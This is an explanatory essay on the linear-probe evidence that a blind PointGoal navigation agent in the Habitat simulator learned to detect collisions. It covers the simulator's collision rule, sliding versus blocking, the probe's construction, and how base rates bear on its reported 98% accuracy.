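# Linear probes as evidence that a navigation agent has learned to detect collisions

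## What was the blind agent, and why ask whether it knows it has hit a wall?

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) reported that a simulated agent without vision, touch or a collision sensor had learned to navigate unfamiliar houses. A linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, could tell from the agent's frozen memory with 98% accuracy whether its last step had hit something. They wrote that this "strongly suggests that the agent has learned a collision sensor".

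The paper was mainly about maps, and whether a network trained only to reach places ends up storing the layout of what it passes on the way. It won one of four outstanding paper awards at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, Wang quotes a committee member who hoped its rigour would inform later studies of learned representations. The collision result takes up only a few paragraphs, but it is a clear example of a very common inference in the study of neural networks, from "a classifier can read this off the network's internal state" to "the network has learned to detect this".

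That step treats several claims as one: that the memory contains information about collisions, that training put it there, that the agent uses it to pick its next move, and that the signal concerns collisions rather than something that tends to occur with them. A classifier's accuracy bears most directly on the first claim.

### The task

Navigation researchers call the task PointGoal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues defined it in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) as reaching a location given by coordinates, such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of where you started". They called it trivial in an empty space, but beyond the systems of 2018 in a realistic, cluttered building the agent had not already explored.

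The blind agent navigates in Habitat, a simulator that runs on three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Its body is a cylinder 0.2 metres across and 1.5 metres tall. At each step it takes one of four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. An attempt, or episode, can last up to 2,000 steps and succeeds only if the agent chooses "stop" within 0.2 metres of the goal.

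Before each action the network receives five things:

- the location of the goal, relative to the starting point
- the agent's current position, relative to the starting point
- its current heading, relative to the heading it started with
- a closeness value, which is the distance to the goal capped at 0.5 metres
- the action it took on the previous step

Wijmans and colleagues added the closeness value because agents without it did not learn to stop reliably. They describe the agent as sensing only egomotion, the change in its own position and heading from one step to the next. But the network actually receives a noise-free running total of these changes since the start of the episode, and would have to compare successive readings to find the change at each step.

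None of the inputs on the list is a collision signal. The simulator can record that an obstacle cut a forward step short (the collision flag), but the agent never receives this record. Later descriptions sometimes get this wrong. For example, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, write that the 2023 agent learned from "collision and egomotion signals". If it had, finding information about collisions in its memory would not be surprising.

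### The network and its memory

Unlike a plain neural network, which uses only its current input, a recurrent network also takes in its own internal state from the previous step, so earlier events can affect what it does now. The blind agent uses a common type of recurrent network called a long short-term memory, or LSTM. Each LSTM unit carries two numbers from step to step, the cell state and the hidden state. The cell state is the unit's memory, and learned "gates" control how much of its old value is kept and how much new input is added. Another gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives.

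The agent's LSTM has three layers of 512 units, each with a hidden state and a cell state:

3 layers × 512 units × 2 states = 3,072 numbers

These 3,072 numbers are the agent's memory. They reset at the start of every episode, so any information they hold about a particular house must come from the current episode. When the researchers limited the agent to its current input, its success fell to nearly zero. The LSTM receives each of the five inputs as 32 numbers, 160 in all. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a probability for each of the four actions and an estimate of the reward still to come.

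The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without being shown good routes. It acted and received a numerical reward, and training adjusted the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Choosing "stop" earns 2.5 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Any other action earns the number of metres by which it shortens the remaining walking distance to the goal, minus 0.001. An unobstructed forward step along the best route therefore earns 0.249, while turning on the spot or walking into a wall and getting nowhere earns −0.001. There is no separate penalty for hitting things, so the reward doesn't label collisions either.

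Training ran for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. For the tests the researchers used 18 other buildings and gave no reward.

### What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a frozen network's internal values and predicts a label from it. "Frozen" means that the network's own weights no longer change. For the blind agent, the label is whether the last step was a collision, and the probe has the form

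probability of collision = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂m₃₀₇₂ + b)

where the m's are the numbers in memory, the w's and b are the probe's own weights, and σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fit the w's and b to examples with known labels, then check the probe on examples it has not met.

Each moment of an episode can be pictured as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The probe looks for a single flat boundary with collisions on one side and all other moments on the other. If such a boundary exists, the two classes are linearly separable.

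*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes under that name and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading at some point in the network without changing the network. The paper also explained why it makes sense to keep probes simple, using the example of a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same lion in raw computer code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run away. A more powerful classifier might extract the answer from the raw code through its own processing. When a weighted sum is enough, the information is already in a form that the next layer of a network could easily use.

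Researchers still use the method on agents of this kind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to the cell states of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, to test whether they encode its future moves. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's well-known weaknesses in work on language models.

### How well the agent navigated

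The usual score for PointGoal is SPL, "success weighted by path length", which Anderson and colleagues proposed. For each episode, let S be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ the length of the shortest possible path, and p the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average over episodes of

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as it needed to scores 0.5, and so does one that walks perfectly but arrives only half the time. (The appendix to the 2023 paper prints "min" in place of "max". This must be a slip, because with "min" every success would score at least 1 and SPL could not fall below the success rate.)

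The best comparison for the blind agent is an older blind agent from *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator. The 2023 study reused that paper's 1,008 test episodes in the Matterport3D buildings. These episodes have goals between 1.2 and 30 metres away and exclude near-straight routes.

| Agent | Success | SPL | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, 2023 | 95.1% | 62.9% | Wijmans and colleagues |
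| Bug algorithm with the better turn supplied | 100% | 46.0% | Wijmans and colleagues |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% | Wijmans and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Blind agent, 2019 | 35% | 25% | *Habitat* |

The 2019 agent trained for only 75 million steps and was limited to 500 actions per episode, which probably explains much of the gap between the two blind agents. The 2023 agent nearly always reached its goal, but by a route noticeably longer than the best one. Dividing its SPL by its success rate gives its average path efficiency on successful runs, about 0.66.

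Bug algorithms are simple navigation rules that Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov described in 1987. The agent heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall to the left or right until it gets past. Choosing the side is the hard part, so Wijmans and colleagues built a version that is always given the better choice. It never failed, but its paths were much less efficient than the blind agent's. Even this version needs a signal that a wall is there before it can start following it.

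These scores date from early 2023 and are now of historical interest. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sighted PointGoal agent trained in simulation reached 92.5% success on a physical robot in a real building. A comparison agent that had the blind agent's four commands and was trained without a realistic model of how the robot moves scored 0% there. By 2026 PointGoal had become partly a source of training data, and *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes 984,000 PointGoal examples used to train a general navigation model. The blind agent is no longer needed as a navigator, but it remains interesting because it has so few inputs that one can list every possible source of a collision signal.

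### The puzzle of the walls

The agent spends most of an episode close to a wall. *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*, a 2023 news item from Georgia Tech, the lead author's university, describes it as having "bumped its way around from room to room". The blind agents of 2019 also stayed close to walls. Wijmans and colleagues found this surprising, since training favours quick arrival and the quickest paths are usually straighter and keep clear of walls.

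The pressure on the agent to reach the goal quickly comes mostly from discounting, a standard part of this kind of training, which shrinks the value of a reward by 1% for every step of delay. A success that comes a hundred steps later is worth about 37% as much. The rewards for progress add little pressure because they add up to the same total on any route. An agent that starts 10 metres away and reaches the goal always collects 10. The penalty of 0.001 per step also adds little, only 0.1 for a hundred wasted steps. Discounting still gives the agent a real incentive to hurry, so its wall-hugging needs an explanation.

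Wijmans and colleagues proposed two causes that work together: the agent is blind, so it can find obstacles only by bumping into them, and it doesn't know the house. The second is obviously true of the test buildings, but they argued that it is also true in training. Every episode sets up a new coordinate system around the agent's starting point, and a blind agent can't look around to recognise the place, so it has no way to tell whether it has been there before.

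To test how unfamiliarity with the house affected the agent's behavior, they trained agents with the same design and procedure, each in only one of three houses, with coordinates fixed to that house. These agents learned the shortest paths, with an average SPL of 99% during training, and did not follow walls. They succeeded on 100% of episodes in the house they trained in and 0% in new houses.

This is fairly good evidence. The same reward produced nearly perfect paths, which rules out the explanation that it is too weak to produce short ones. An SPL of 99% also leaves hardly any room for detours along walls. The experiment changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, and a run with one house and shifting coordinates would have shown how much each contributes. Separating the two effects matters less for the hypothesis itself, because an agent that knows the house but not where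 in it the episode began is still partly lost.

The other proposed cause is harder to test. By design, the agent can find obstacles only by running into them, but the design doesn't determine whether a collision has any lasting effect inside the network. Without one, collisions would be useless for exploring. *ProDapt* (Pizarro Bejarano, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which deals with robot arms that operate without cameras, describes what happens to a controller that acts only on its current reading. It hits the obstacle, backs away, and, with no trace of the contact left, repeatedly drives into the same obstacle until chance or drift carries it past.

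So Wijmans and colleagues trained the linear probe to test whether the agent's memory contains information about collisions. If the probe had failed, that would have cast doubt on their explanation of why the agent follows walls. Its success is consistent with that explanation, but an agent could store readable information about its collisions and still follow walls for some other reason.

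## How can a collision be worked out from movement alone?

Wijmans and colleagues explain that if the agent tries to move forward and the resulting egomotion is "atypical", it has probably hit something. The blind agent could in principle infer this, because it receives its position and its previous action. How hard the inference is depends on how much a collision changes the agent's movement, and in Habitat the change is often small.

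### When the simulator records a collision

Habitat does not simulate forces or solid bodies for an agent of this kind. It uses a navigation mesh, which is a map of the places where the agent's cylinder can stand. If a forward step would end off the mesh, the simulator substitutes an endpoint that is on it, then checks whether the substitution made the step shorter. The check is a few lines long and appears in Meta's *object_controls.py*, a file in Habitat's source code. The simulator sets the collision flag when

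(distance moved)² + 0.00001 < (distance commanded)²

For a forward step of 0.25 metres, the right-hand side is 0.0625. The flag is therefore set whenever the agent moves less than 0.24998 metres, about a fiftieth of a millimetre short of the full step. The constant 0.00001 is there only to absorb rounding errors. The commanded distance for a turn is zero, so the left-hand side can't be smaller than the right, and only forward steps can set the flag.

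The rule checks only whether the agent moved less far than it should have, not whether it ended up at the commanded point. According to a comment in the file, the programmers chose this because an agent climbing stairs ends up higher than the commanded point without having hit anything.

### Sliding and blocking

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes two simulator settings that determine what happens to the agent after contact. With sliding, the simulator moves the step's forbidden endpoint back onto the mesh, so the agent travels along the edge of the obstacle. With blocking, the simulator rejects the step and the agent stays at or near its starting point. Turns work the same way under both settings.

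As an idealised case, suppose the agent is already touching a long straight wall and steps forward at an angle θ to it. With sliding, the agent keeps only the part of its motion that runs along the wall, so it moves 0.25 × cos θ metres. Because it moves along the wall instead of in the direction it is facing, it also shifts sideways relative to that direction by 0.25 × cos θ × sin θ metres.

| Angle between heading and wall | Distance moved | Shortfall | Sideways shift | Collision flag |
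|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (head-on) | 0 m | 250 mm | 0 mm | yes |
| 30° | 0.217 m | 33 mm | 108 mm | yes |
| 5° | 0.249 m | 1 mm | 22 mm | yes |
| 1° | 0.24996 m | 0.04 mm | 4 mm | yes |
| 0.5° | 0.24999 m | 0.01 mm | 2 mm | no |

The simulator sets the flag when sin² θ is greater than 0.00001 / 0.0625, or 0.00016, which happens at angles above about 0.7 degrees. It therefore gives the same label to a head-on crash that stops the agent completely and a brush that shortens its step by a twentieth of a millimetre.

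A glancing contact barely changes the distance the agent covers. It changes the direction somewhat more, so direction is a better clue than distance. At small angles, the shortfall in distance shrinks with the square of the angle, while the sideways shift shrinks only in proportion to it. At 5 degrees, the sideways shift is more than twenty times the shortfall.

With blocking, the inference is much easier. The agent chose "forward" and is still where it was, or close to it.

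### How much a "did not move" rule misses

Some navigation software has no access to the simulator's collision flag and treats a failure to move as a sign of contact. Pham and colleagues tested this rule in VLN-SAFE, a benchmark of collisions for agents that follow written directions such as "go downstairs, turn left". Their version reports a contact if the agent chose "forward" and moved less than 0.0001 metres. They ran six published agents on 1,839 episodes with sliding on. In the episodes where the simulator's flag recorded at least one collision, the rule reported no contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of cases, depending on the agent.

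The idealised wall helps explain these numbers. An agent would move less than 0.0001 metres along a straight wall only if it met the wall within about 0.02 degrees of head-on. In a real house the rule also detects an agent wedged in a corner, but most contacts are slides, which the rule misses. For ETP-R1, one of the six agents, the rule indicated a contact in 6.4% of successful episodes, compared with 41.7% according to the flag.

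The miss rate counts episodes, so it doesn't give the share of individual contacts that the rule misses. Unlike the blind agent, these agents also had cameras and were presumably trying to stay off the walls. Still, the comparison shows that "detecting collisions" can mean two different things. If the blind agent's world used blocking, a network could get nearly every case right by registering forward commands that produced no movement. That method would miss a large share of the steps the simulator labels as collisions if the world used sliding, so the network would need a finer test.

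### Which setting did the blind agent have?

Sliding comes from video games, where it stops a player from getting stuck on door frames. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) found it in many of the simulators then used for navigation research, and found that agents had learned to exploit it. An agent in contact with an obstacle could push forward and slide around a corner. The simulator then measured the step as a straight line from start to finish. That line could pass through the wall, so some paths scored as shorter than the shortest possible one. On a real robot this fails badly, because the bump sensors stop the robot on contact.

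To measure the harm sliding does, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room, built a replica of it in Habitat and ran nine navigation agents in both places. With sliding on, an agent's success rate in simulation barely predicted its success on the robot (correlation 0.18). They then searched over the simulator's settings for the best match, and the correlation rose to 0.844. The best settings had sliding off and no added movement noise. The original settings also had no added noise, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

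Sliding remained Habitat's default. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) checked the public code of six navigation projects and found that five turned sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on and had reported strong results for a small network trained from scratch to find the place shown in a photograph. When Monaci and colleagues trained an agent of the same design in both settings, it succeeded in 83.6% of episodes with sliding and 31.7% without. They describe turning sliding off as the consensus in the field, but that consensus doesn't extend to research on following written directions, where Pham and colleagues describe sliding as the usual setting and found only three papers that state which setting they used.

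Wijmans and colleagues don't state whether their agent could slide, and the circumstantial evidence is mixed. Four of the paper's six authors, including Wijmans, had also worked on the study by Kadian and colleagues, so they knew about the problem. But sliding was the default, and the blind agent has the same body and turning angle as the agents in the original 2019 Habitat experiments, which could slide. The team released its code, according to kandi's *emergence-of-maps*, an entry in a software directory, and the configuration files should show whether sliding was enabled. The check by Monaci and colleagues did not cover that code.

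The choice of sliding or blocking affects not only how hard the inference is but also how common collisions are, and so the base rate against which to judge a probe. For the six agents in VLN-SAFE, collisions made up an average of 4% to 8% of the steps in an episode with sliding and 14% to 62% with blocking, where an agent can push at the same spot repeatedly.

Whether sliding was on also bears on why the blind agent stays so close to walls. With sliding, an agent that presses into a wall at 30 degrees still covers 87% of the distance it would cover in the open, so leaning on walls slows it only a little. With blocking, it would have to stop and turn each time. Ease of movement can't be the whole explanation, since the agents trained in a single house did not follow walls, presumably under the same setting. But if sliding was on, following a wall by touch was much easier than it would be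 for a physical robot.

### What the network has to compute

Whichever setting applied, the network has to process the blind agent's inputs before a linear probe could tell whether the agent has collided.

Since the inputs give only running totals, the agent must keep its previous position in memory and subtract it from the new one. It must do this quite precisely, because when it is 20 metres from its starting point, the 33-millimetre shortfall from a slide at 30 degrees is less than 0.2% of the distance it is tracking.

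Subtracting the old position from the new one gives the displacement, which can be drawn as an arrow on the floor plan. If all the arrows start from the same point, the tips for free forward steps lie on a circle of radius 0.25 metres, because each of these steps moves the agent exactly that far in the direction it is facing. The agent turns by exactly 10 degrees at a time, so these tips occupy just 36 points on the circle. The arrows for collisions end inside it. No straight line can put the points of the circle on one side and its centre on the other, so a weighted sum of the displacement's two coordinates can't separate free steps from collisions.

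One might hope that adding the agent's heading to the sum would fix this. It doesn't, as four forward steps are enough to show:

| Heading | Displacement | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| north | 0.25 m north | no |
| south | 0.25 m south | no |
| north | none | yes |
| south | none | yes |

Suppose the four steps come from different episodes but start at the same coordinates, with the same goal far away. The two free displacements add up to zero, as do the two blocked ones. Each pair also contains one north heading and one south heading. Any weighted sum of the inputs must therefore have the same total over the two free steps as over the two collisions. But a linear probe would have to score both collisions above its threshold and both free steps below it, which would make the totals different. So no linear probe on the raw inputs can get all four right, even with the previous position included,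 however the heading is written as numbers.

This rules out a perfect linear readout of the inputs, but a fairly accurate one is still possible, especially if most steps are not collisions and the probe can score well by usually predicting no collision.

What solves the problem is a change of viewpoint, from "how far north and east did the agent move?" to "how far did it move in the direction it was facing?" If φ is the heading, measured from the x-axis, and Δx and Δy are the two parts of the displacement, the forward distance is

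f = Δx × cos φ + Δy × sin φ

Now let a be 1 if the last action was "forward" and 0 otherwise, and compute the score

a − f / 0.25

On a flat floor, a free forward step scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a turn scores 0 − 0 = 0. A collision always scores above 0, because the agent moved less than 0.25 metres in total and therefore less than 0.25 metres forward. The score is a weighted sum of a and f, so once a network holds these two numbers in its memory, collisions are linearly separable from everything else.

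In the idealised case of sliding along a wall, the score is exactly sin² θ, where θ is the angle between the agent's heading and the wall. The score is 1 for a head-on collision, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0.008 at 5 degrees. A perfect classifier would have to place its boundary at 0.00016. A linear probe trained on examples is unlikely to find a boundary that close to zero, so glancing contacts may explain some of the 2% of cases that the 2023 probe misclassified.

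The difficult part is the formula for f, which multiplies the displacement by functions of the heading. A weighted sum can't multiply one input by another, but an LSTM can, because its gates multiply one internal value by another. Comparing the squared distance Δx² + Δy² with 0.0625, as the simulator does, avoids the heading altogether, but it requires squaring, which a weighted sum can't do either. The network need not do either calculation exactly. With only 36 possible headings, a rough approximation for each range of directions might be enough.

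So if a linear probe can separate collisions perfectly in the agent's memory, the necessary nonlinear computation must happen between the inputs and the memory. This doesn't show that the computation had to be learned, since a network with random weights also transforms its inputs nonlinearly.

### The same idea in robotics

Engineers use this principle on robot arms that have no touch-sensitive skin. *Robot Collisions*, a 2017 survey by Sami Haddadin, Alessandro De Luca and Alin Albu-Schäffer, reviews the methods. The controller uses a mathematical model to predict how the arm should move given the forces its motors apply, then compares the prediction with measurements from sensors in the joints. If the difference, called the residual, exceeds a set threshold, the controller treats this as a push from something outside the arm. One common version tracks the arm's momentum. The model can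 account for the effects of the motors and gravity, so an unexplained change in momentum suggests contact.

The score a − f / 0.25 is a simple residual. It measures how far the agent's actual forward movement fell short of the expected distance, as a fraction of a full step. The expected distance is 0.25 metres after a "forward" command and zero after a turn. An engineer writes the model of a robot arm by hand, but the blind agent would have to learn from experience how far an unobstructed step should move it, and it is never directly rewarded for doing so.

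If the threshold for a real arm is too low, friction and errors in the model set off false alarms, and if it is too high, the controller misses light contacts. The blind agent doesn't face this trade-off because nothing in its world is uncertain.

### What noise would change

Wijmans and colleagues added no noise to the agent's movements or sensors, and they list the lack of movement noise among the study's limitations. Every unobstructed step is exactly 0.25 metres long, and the agent receives its exact position afterwards, so even a slight difference from that length means the agent has collided with something.

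Real robots don't move so exactly. Kadian and colleagues modelled the movement of a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot by drawing each step at random from a bell curve based on measurements of the real machine, and the same list of commands could then lead to very different places. Noise like this spreads the free steps from a circle into a fuzzy ring, which makes glancing contacts hard to pick out. A free step that came out 1 centimetre short would cover the same forward distance as a slide along a wall at about 12 degrees. The sideways movement would help to tell them apart, since a real slide at that angle also shifts the agent sideways by about 5 centimetres, but this shift would be smaller at smaller angles and so less help.

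The collision flag would stay exact. In Meta's code, the simulator first carries out the move and then compares the result with what the navigation mesh allows, so if the noise is part of the move, the comparison already accounts for it. The agent receives only the outcome, so the noise would make the network's evidence less reliable, and even an ideal network could not predict the probe's labels with perfect accuracy.

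Errors in the position sensor could do even more harm. Kadian and colleagues checked LoCoBot's position estimates with a tape measure and found an average error of about 7 centimetres when the estimates came from a laser scanner, and about 40 centimetres when they came from wheel rotation and motion sensors. The forward step is only 25 centimetres. Detecting a collision depends on the difference between two successive readings, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. If the errors are independent, a typical 7-centimetre error in each reading becomes about 10 centimetres in the difference. A head-on collision would usually still be visible, but a 30-degree slide, with its 3-centimetre shortfall and 11-centimetre sideways shift, would be hard to tell from a free step.

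A further weakness of measuring movement by wheel rotation is that a robot's wheels can keep spinning while it pushes against a wall, so the sensor registers movement even though the robot is stationary. Collisions can be worked out from movement only if the movement is measured independently of the command to move.

With noisy movement, one step would often not be enough to detect a collision, and the network would have to combine evidence from several. Researchers who need reliable collision signals can avoid this problem by supplying them directly. *Collision Replay* (Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey, 2021) used a sensor that reported each collision of an agent moving through Habitat with noise based on LoCoBot. The recorded collisions were then used to train a network to estimate the distance to obstacles from images.

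## How was the probe built, and what did it find?

Wijmans and colleagues give the recipe for their probe in half a page of their appendix, and nearly all of it is standard practice.

### Collecting the examples

The researchers ran the trained agent through episodes in its training houses and recorded 10 million examples, each pairing the agent's memory after a step with the collision flag for that step. They drew 1 million of these at random to fit the probe.

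They then standardised each of the 3,072 numbers separately, by subtracting its average over the examples and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (mᵢ − averageᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

Standardising the inputs makes the probe's weights comparable. An LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, but its cell values can be much larger. Without standardising, a small weight might mean that a value hardly matters, or only that the value tends to be large. The researchers later ranked the values by weight, so they needed to rule out the second possibility. Standardising can't make collisions linearly separable if they weren't already, since a probe on the raw values could reach the same answers with different weights.

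To test the probe, the researchers repeated the procedure on the validation data, in houses new to both the agent and the probe. They collected "200,00 samples" according to the appendix, presumably 200,000, and cut these to 20,000. Using new houses makes the test stricter because neighbouring steps of an episode often leave the agent's memory in similar states. If the researchers had instead tested the probe on random steps held back from the training episodes, it could have scored well on near copies of its training examples.

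### Fitting the probe

The probe is a logistic classifier. It adds up the weighted z's and b, and the curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into p, the probability of a collision. By the usual convention, it answers "collision" when p is above 0.5, which happens when the total is positive. The standard way to fit such a classifier, and the one Alain and Bengio used for their probes, is to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one example, with y = 1 for a collision and y = 0 otherwise, the loss is

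−[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. For a step that was a collision, the loss is about 0.01 if the probe predicts a collision with probability 0.99, and about 4.6 if it predicts one with probability 0.01.

Wijmans and colleagues fitted the weights with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts them a little at a time. They went through the million examples 20 times, making one adjustment per batch of 256 examples, or about 78,000 in total. Alain and Bengio point out that this kind of fitting problem has no local minima (false solutions where fitting could get stuck), so the starting weights matter little.

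They also warn that a probe with too many inputs can memorise its labels, which would make its score meaningless. That is unlikely here, because the probe had more than 300 examples for each of its 3,073 parameters and was scored on houses that weren't used to train it.

The agent's network stayed frozen while the probe was trained. If its weights had been free to change, training on a million labelled examples could have built a collision detector into the network's memory, whether or not learning to navigate had already produced one. Alain and Bengio prevent this by blocking the probe's error signal from reaching the network. Any information the probe finds was therefore already in the memory before anyone supplied a collision label.

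### Detection, not anticipation

The order of events at each step determines what kind of ability the probe can test:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The simulator carries it out and sets the collision flag if an obstacle shortened the move.
3. The network receives the new position and heading, along with the action just taken, and updates its memory.
4. The probe takes this updated memory and classifies the action from item 1.

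By item 4, the network has already received evidence of the collision. Wijmans and colleagues say that the memory "predicts" collisions in the statistical sense, in which one can predict something that has already happened. To test whether the memory anticipates collisions, they would have had to give the probe the memory from before the step, and the paper reports no such test. Success would require some information about where the wall is.

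The gap between the two abilities narrows when an agent keeps pushing at the same spot. Pham and colleagues tested a simple warning rule with blocking on. The rule flagged a forward step if an earlier one from almost the same position and heading had moved the agent less than 1 centimetre. It caught between 82% and 99% of collisions, depending on the agent, and raised one false alarm across all the runs, but it could not warn of the first contact at a new spot. A record of past collisions is therefore useful for avoiding later ones, though the 2023 probe tested only whether the memory registers the most recent step.

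### From 3,072 numbers to ten

The probe classified 98% of the test samples correctly. Wijmans and colleagues then looked for a small part of the memory that would do nearly as well, by refitting the probe with an L1 penalty. This adds a charge for the total size of the weights:

loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

With this penalty, a weight stays away from zero only if it reduces the prediction errors by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so weights that help only slightly end up at or very close to zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights grows more slowly near zero and tends to leave many small weights in place. The setting λ controls how steeply the penalty grows.

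The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1,000. For each probe, they ranked the 3,072 numbers by the size of their weights and found how few of the top-ranked ones they needed to retain 99% of that probe's performance. They chose the λ whose probe needed the fewest numbers without a substantial loss of accuracy.

This left ten numbers, which the paper calls "neurons", or 0.3% of the memory. With only these ten, the probe was still 96% accurate. If "performance" in the 99% rule means accuracy, the penalised probe must have scored about 97% with all its inputs, so roughly half of the drop from 98% came from the penalty and half from discarding the other 3,062 neurons. The discarded neurons may also contain information about collisions, because an L1 penalty tends to drop neurons that duplicate others.

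### The four clusters

Ten dimensions are still too many to draw, so the researchers made a two-dimensional picture with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, compare the points to physical particles that all repel each other, while each is also attracted to its nearest neighbours from the original space. When the points settle, groups of neighbours form separate clusters.

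Wijmans and colleagues ran the method on 20,000 memory states and displayed 1,500 of them. The states formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward steps that met no obstacle, and two for turns.

The t-SNE clusters are only partly independent confirmation of the probe, because although the algorithm doesn't receive the collision labels, the researchers had used them to choose the ten neurons. The separate clusters for turns are less expected, since the probe's label puts turns and free forward steps in the same class. However, the network receives its previous action as an input, so it could separate turns from forward steps by passing that input along. Only the split between free forward steps and collisions requires comparing the command with the movement that followed.

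The gaps between the islands can also mislead. Kobak and Berens warn that the relative position of clusters in an ordinary t-SNE plot is almost arbitrary. The 2023 study adopted their remedies, which include starting from a layout that already reflects the largest differences in the data. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one can't always infer from the plot how strongly the original data cluster. In one of its examples, points that were all nearly the same distance apart form two distinct islands. The probe's 96% accuracy is better evidence of a boundary than the plot, because the probe's boundary lies in the ten-dimensional space itself.

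Wijmans and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a collision sensor and that the ten neurons "essentially predict *all* collisions and movement of the agent". Whether the accuracy figures support the word "all" depends on how often the agent collides.

### What 98% could hide

The paper compares the probe's 98% accuracy with the 50% that random guessing would achieve however common collisions are. This is a very weak baseline, because if collisions are rare, always answering "no collision" scores far higher without using the memory at all. The paper reports neither the base rate nor any balancing of the two classes for this probe, and its description of random sampling suggests that they were not balanced. It does adjust for class imbalance in the loss function of the network that decoded maps from memory. It also includes an untrained control for the maps, but not for this probe.

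With 20,000 test samples, 98% accuracy means 400 errors. If 20% of the samples (4,000) were collisions and every error was a missed collision, the probe missed 10% of the collisions. If only 5% (1,000) were collisions, the same 400 errors could mean that it missed 40% of them, and always answering "no" would have scored 95%.

Three other measures separate these possibilities:

- Recall is the share of actual collisions that the probe labels as collisions.
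- Precision is the share of its "collision" answers that are correct.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on collisions (the recall) and one on all other steps. *PULSE* (2026), which makes predictions about cancer survivors from passively collected data, uses it as its main measure for yes-or-no questions because it gives both classes equal weight whatever the base rate.

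Always giving the same answer gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong. The table shows the worst cases, in which every error is a missed collision.

| Base rate | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Collisions missed at 98% accuracy | Balanced accuracy at 98% accuracy | Collisions missed at 96% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | up to 4% | at least 98% | up to 8% |
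| 20% | 80% | up to 10% | at least 95% | up to 20% |
| 5% | 95% | up to 40% | at least 80% | up to 80% |

The errors could instead all be false alarms. At a base rate of 5%, the probe would then find all 1,000 collisions but wrongly flag 400 other steps, giving 100% recall and 71% precision. The actual errors are probably a mix of misses and false alarms. When one class is rare, a classifier fitted in the ordinary way tends to assign doubtful cases to the common class, which makes misses more likely than false alarms. Giving the rare class extra weight shifts the errors towards false alarms. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), linear probes fitted with this extra weight to recognise two rare cell types had high recall but low precision.

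High accuracy can even hide a complete failure. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested whether language models can tell when to speak up in a group conversation. Speaking up was appropriate at about 13% of the moments in their data. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered without reasoning first, it missed every such moment in their test and would have interrupted at 6.5% of the others. At a base rate of 13%, these results give an accuracy of 81% but a balanced accuracy of only 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

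The blind agent's probe was 98% accurate, which a probe that always answered "no" would match only if the base rate of collisions were 2%. The lowest rate that Pham and colleagues measured for their six agents was 4%. Those agents had cameras, whereas the blind agent spends most of its time beside walls, so its base rate was probably higher than theirs under the same sliding or blocking setting. Even at a base rate of 5%, the probe must have detected at least 60% of the collisions. It is therefore quite safe to conclude that the agent's memory contains information about collisions, but it is unclear how complete that information is.

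The result for the ten neurons depends more on how common collisions were. At a base rate of 4%, always answering "no" would match their 96% accuracy. At 5%, the neurons might have detected as few as a fifth of the collisions, while at 20% they would have detected at least four fifths. "Essentially *all*" is therefore a fair description only if collisions were common.

### Easy points from turns

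Turns can't set the collision flag, so a probe that reads the last action from the agent's memory can classify every turn correctly even if the memory holds no information about collisions. Distinguishing forward steps that collided from those that didn't is harder, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on forward steps separately.

The probe's overall accuracy could overstate its accuracy on forward steps, because many test samples may have been turns. In another part of the study, the agent travelled an average of 89.1 metres in 1,000 steps. At 0.25 metres per step, that takes at least 356 forward steps, so up to 64% of its actions could have been turns. The true share is lower if many forward steps were cut short. If turns made up 60% of the test samples and the probe got all of them right, all 400 errors would fall among 8,000 forward steps, and its accuracy on those would be 95% instead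 of 98%. If 5% of all samples were collisions, always answering "no" would be right on 87.5% of the forward steps.

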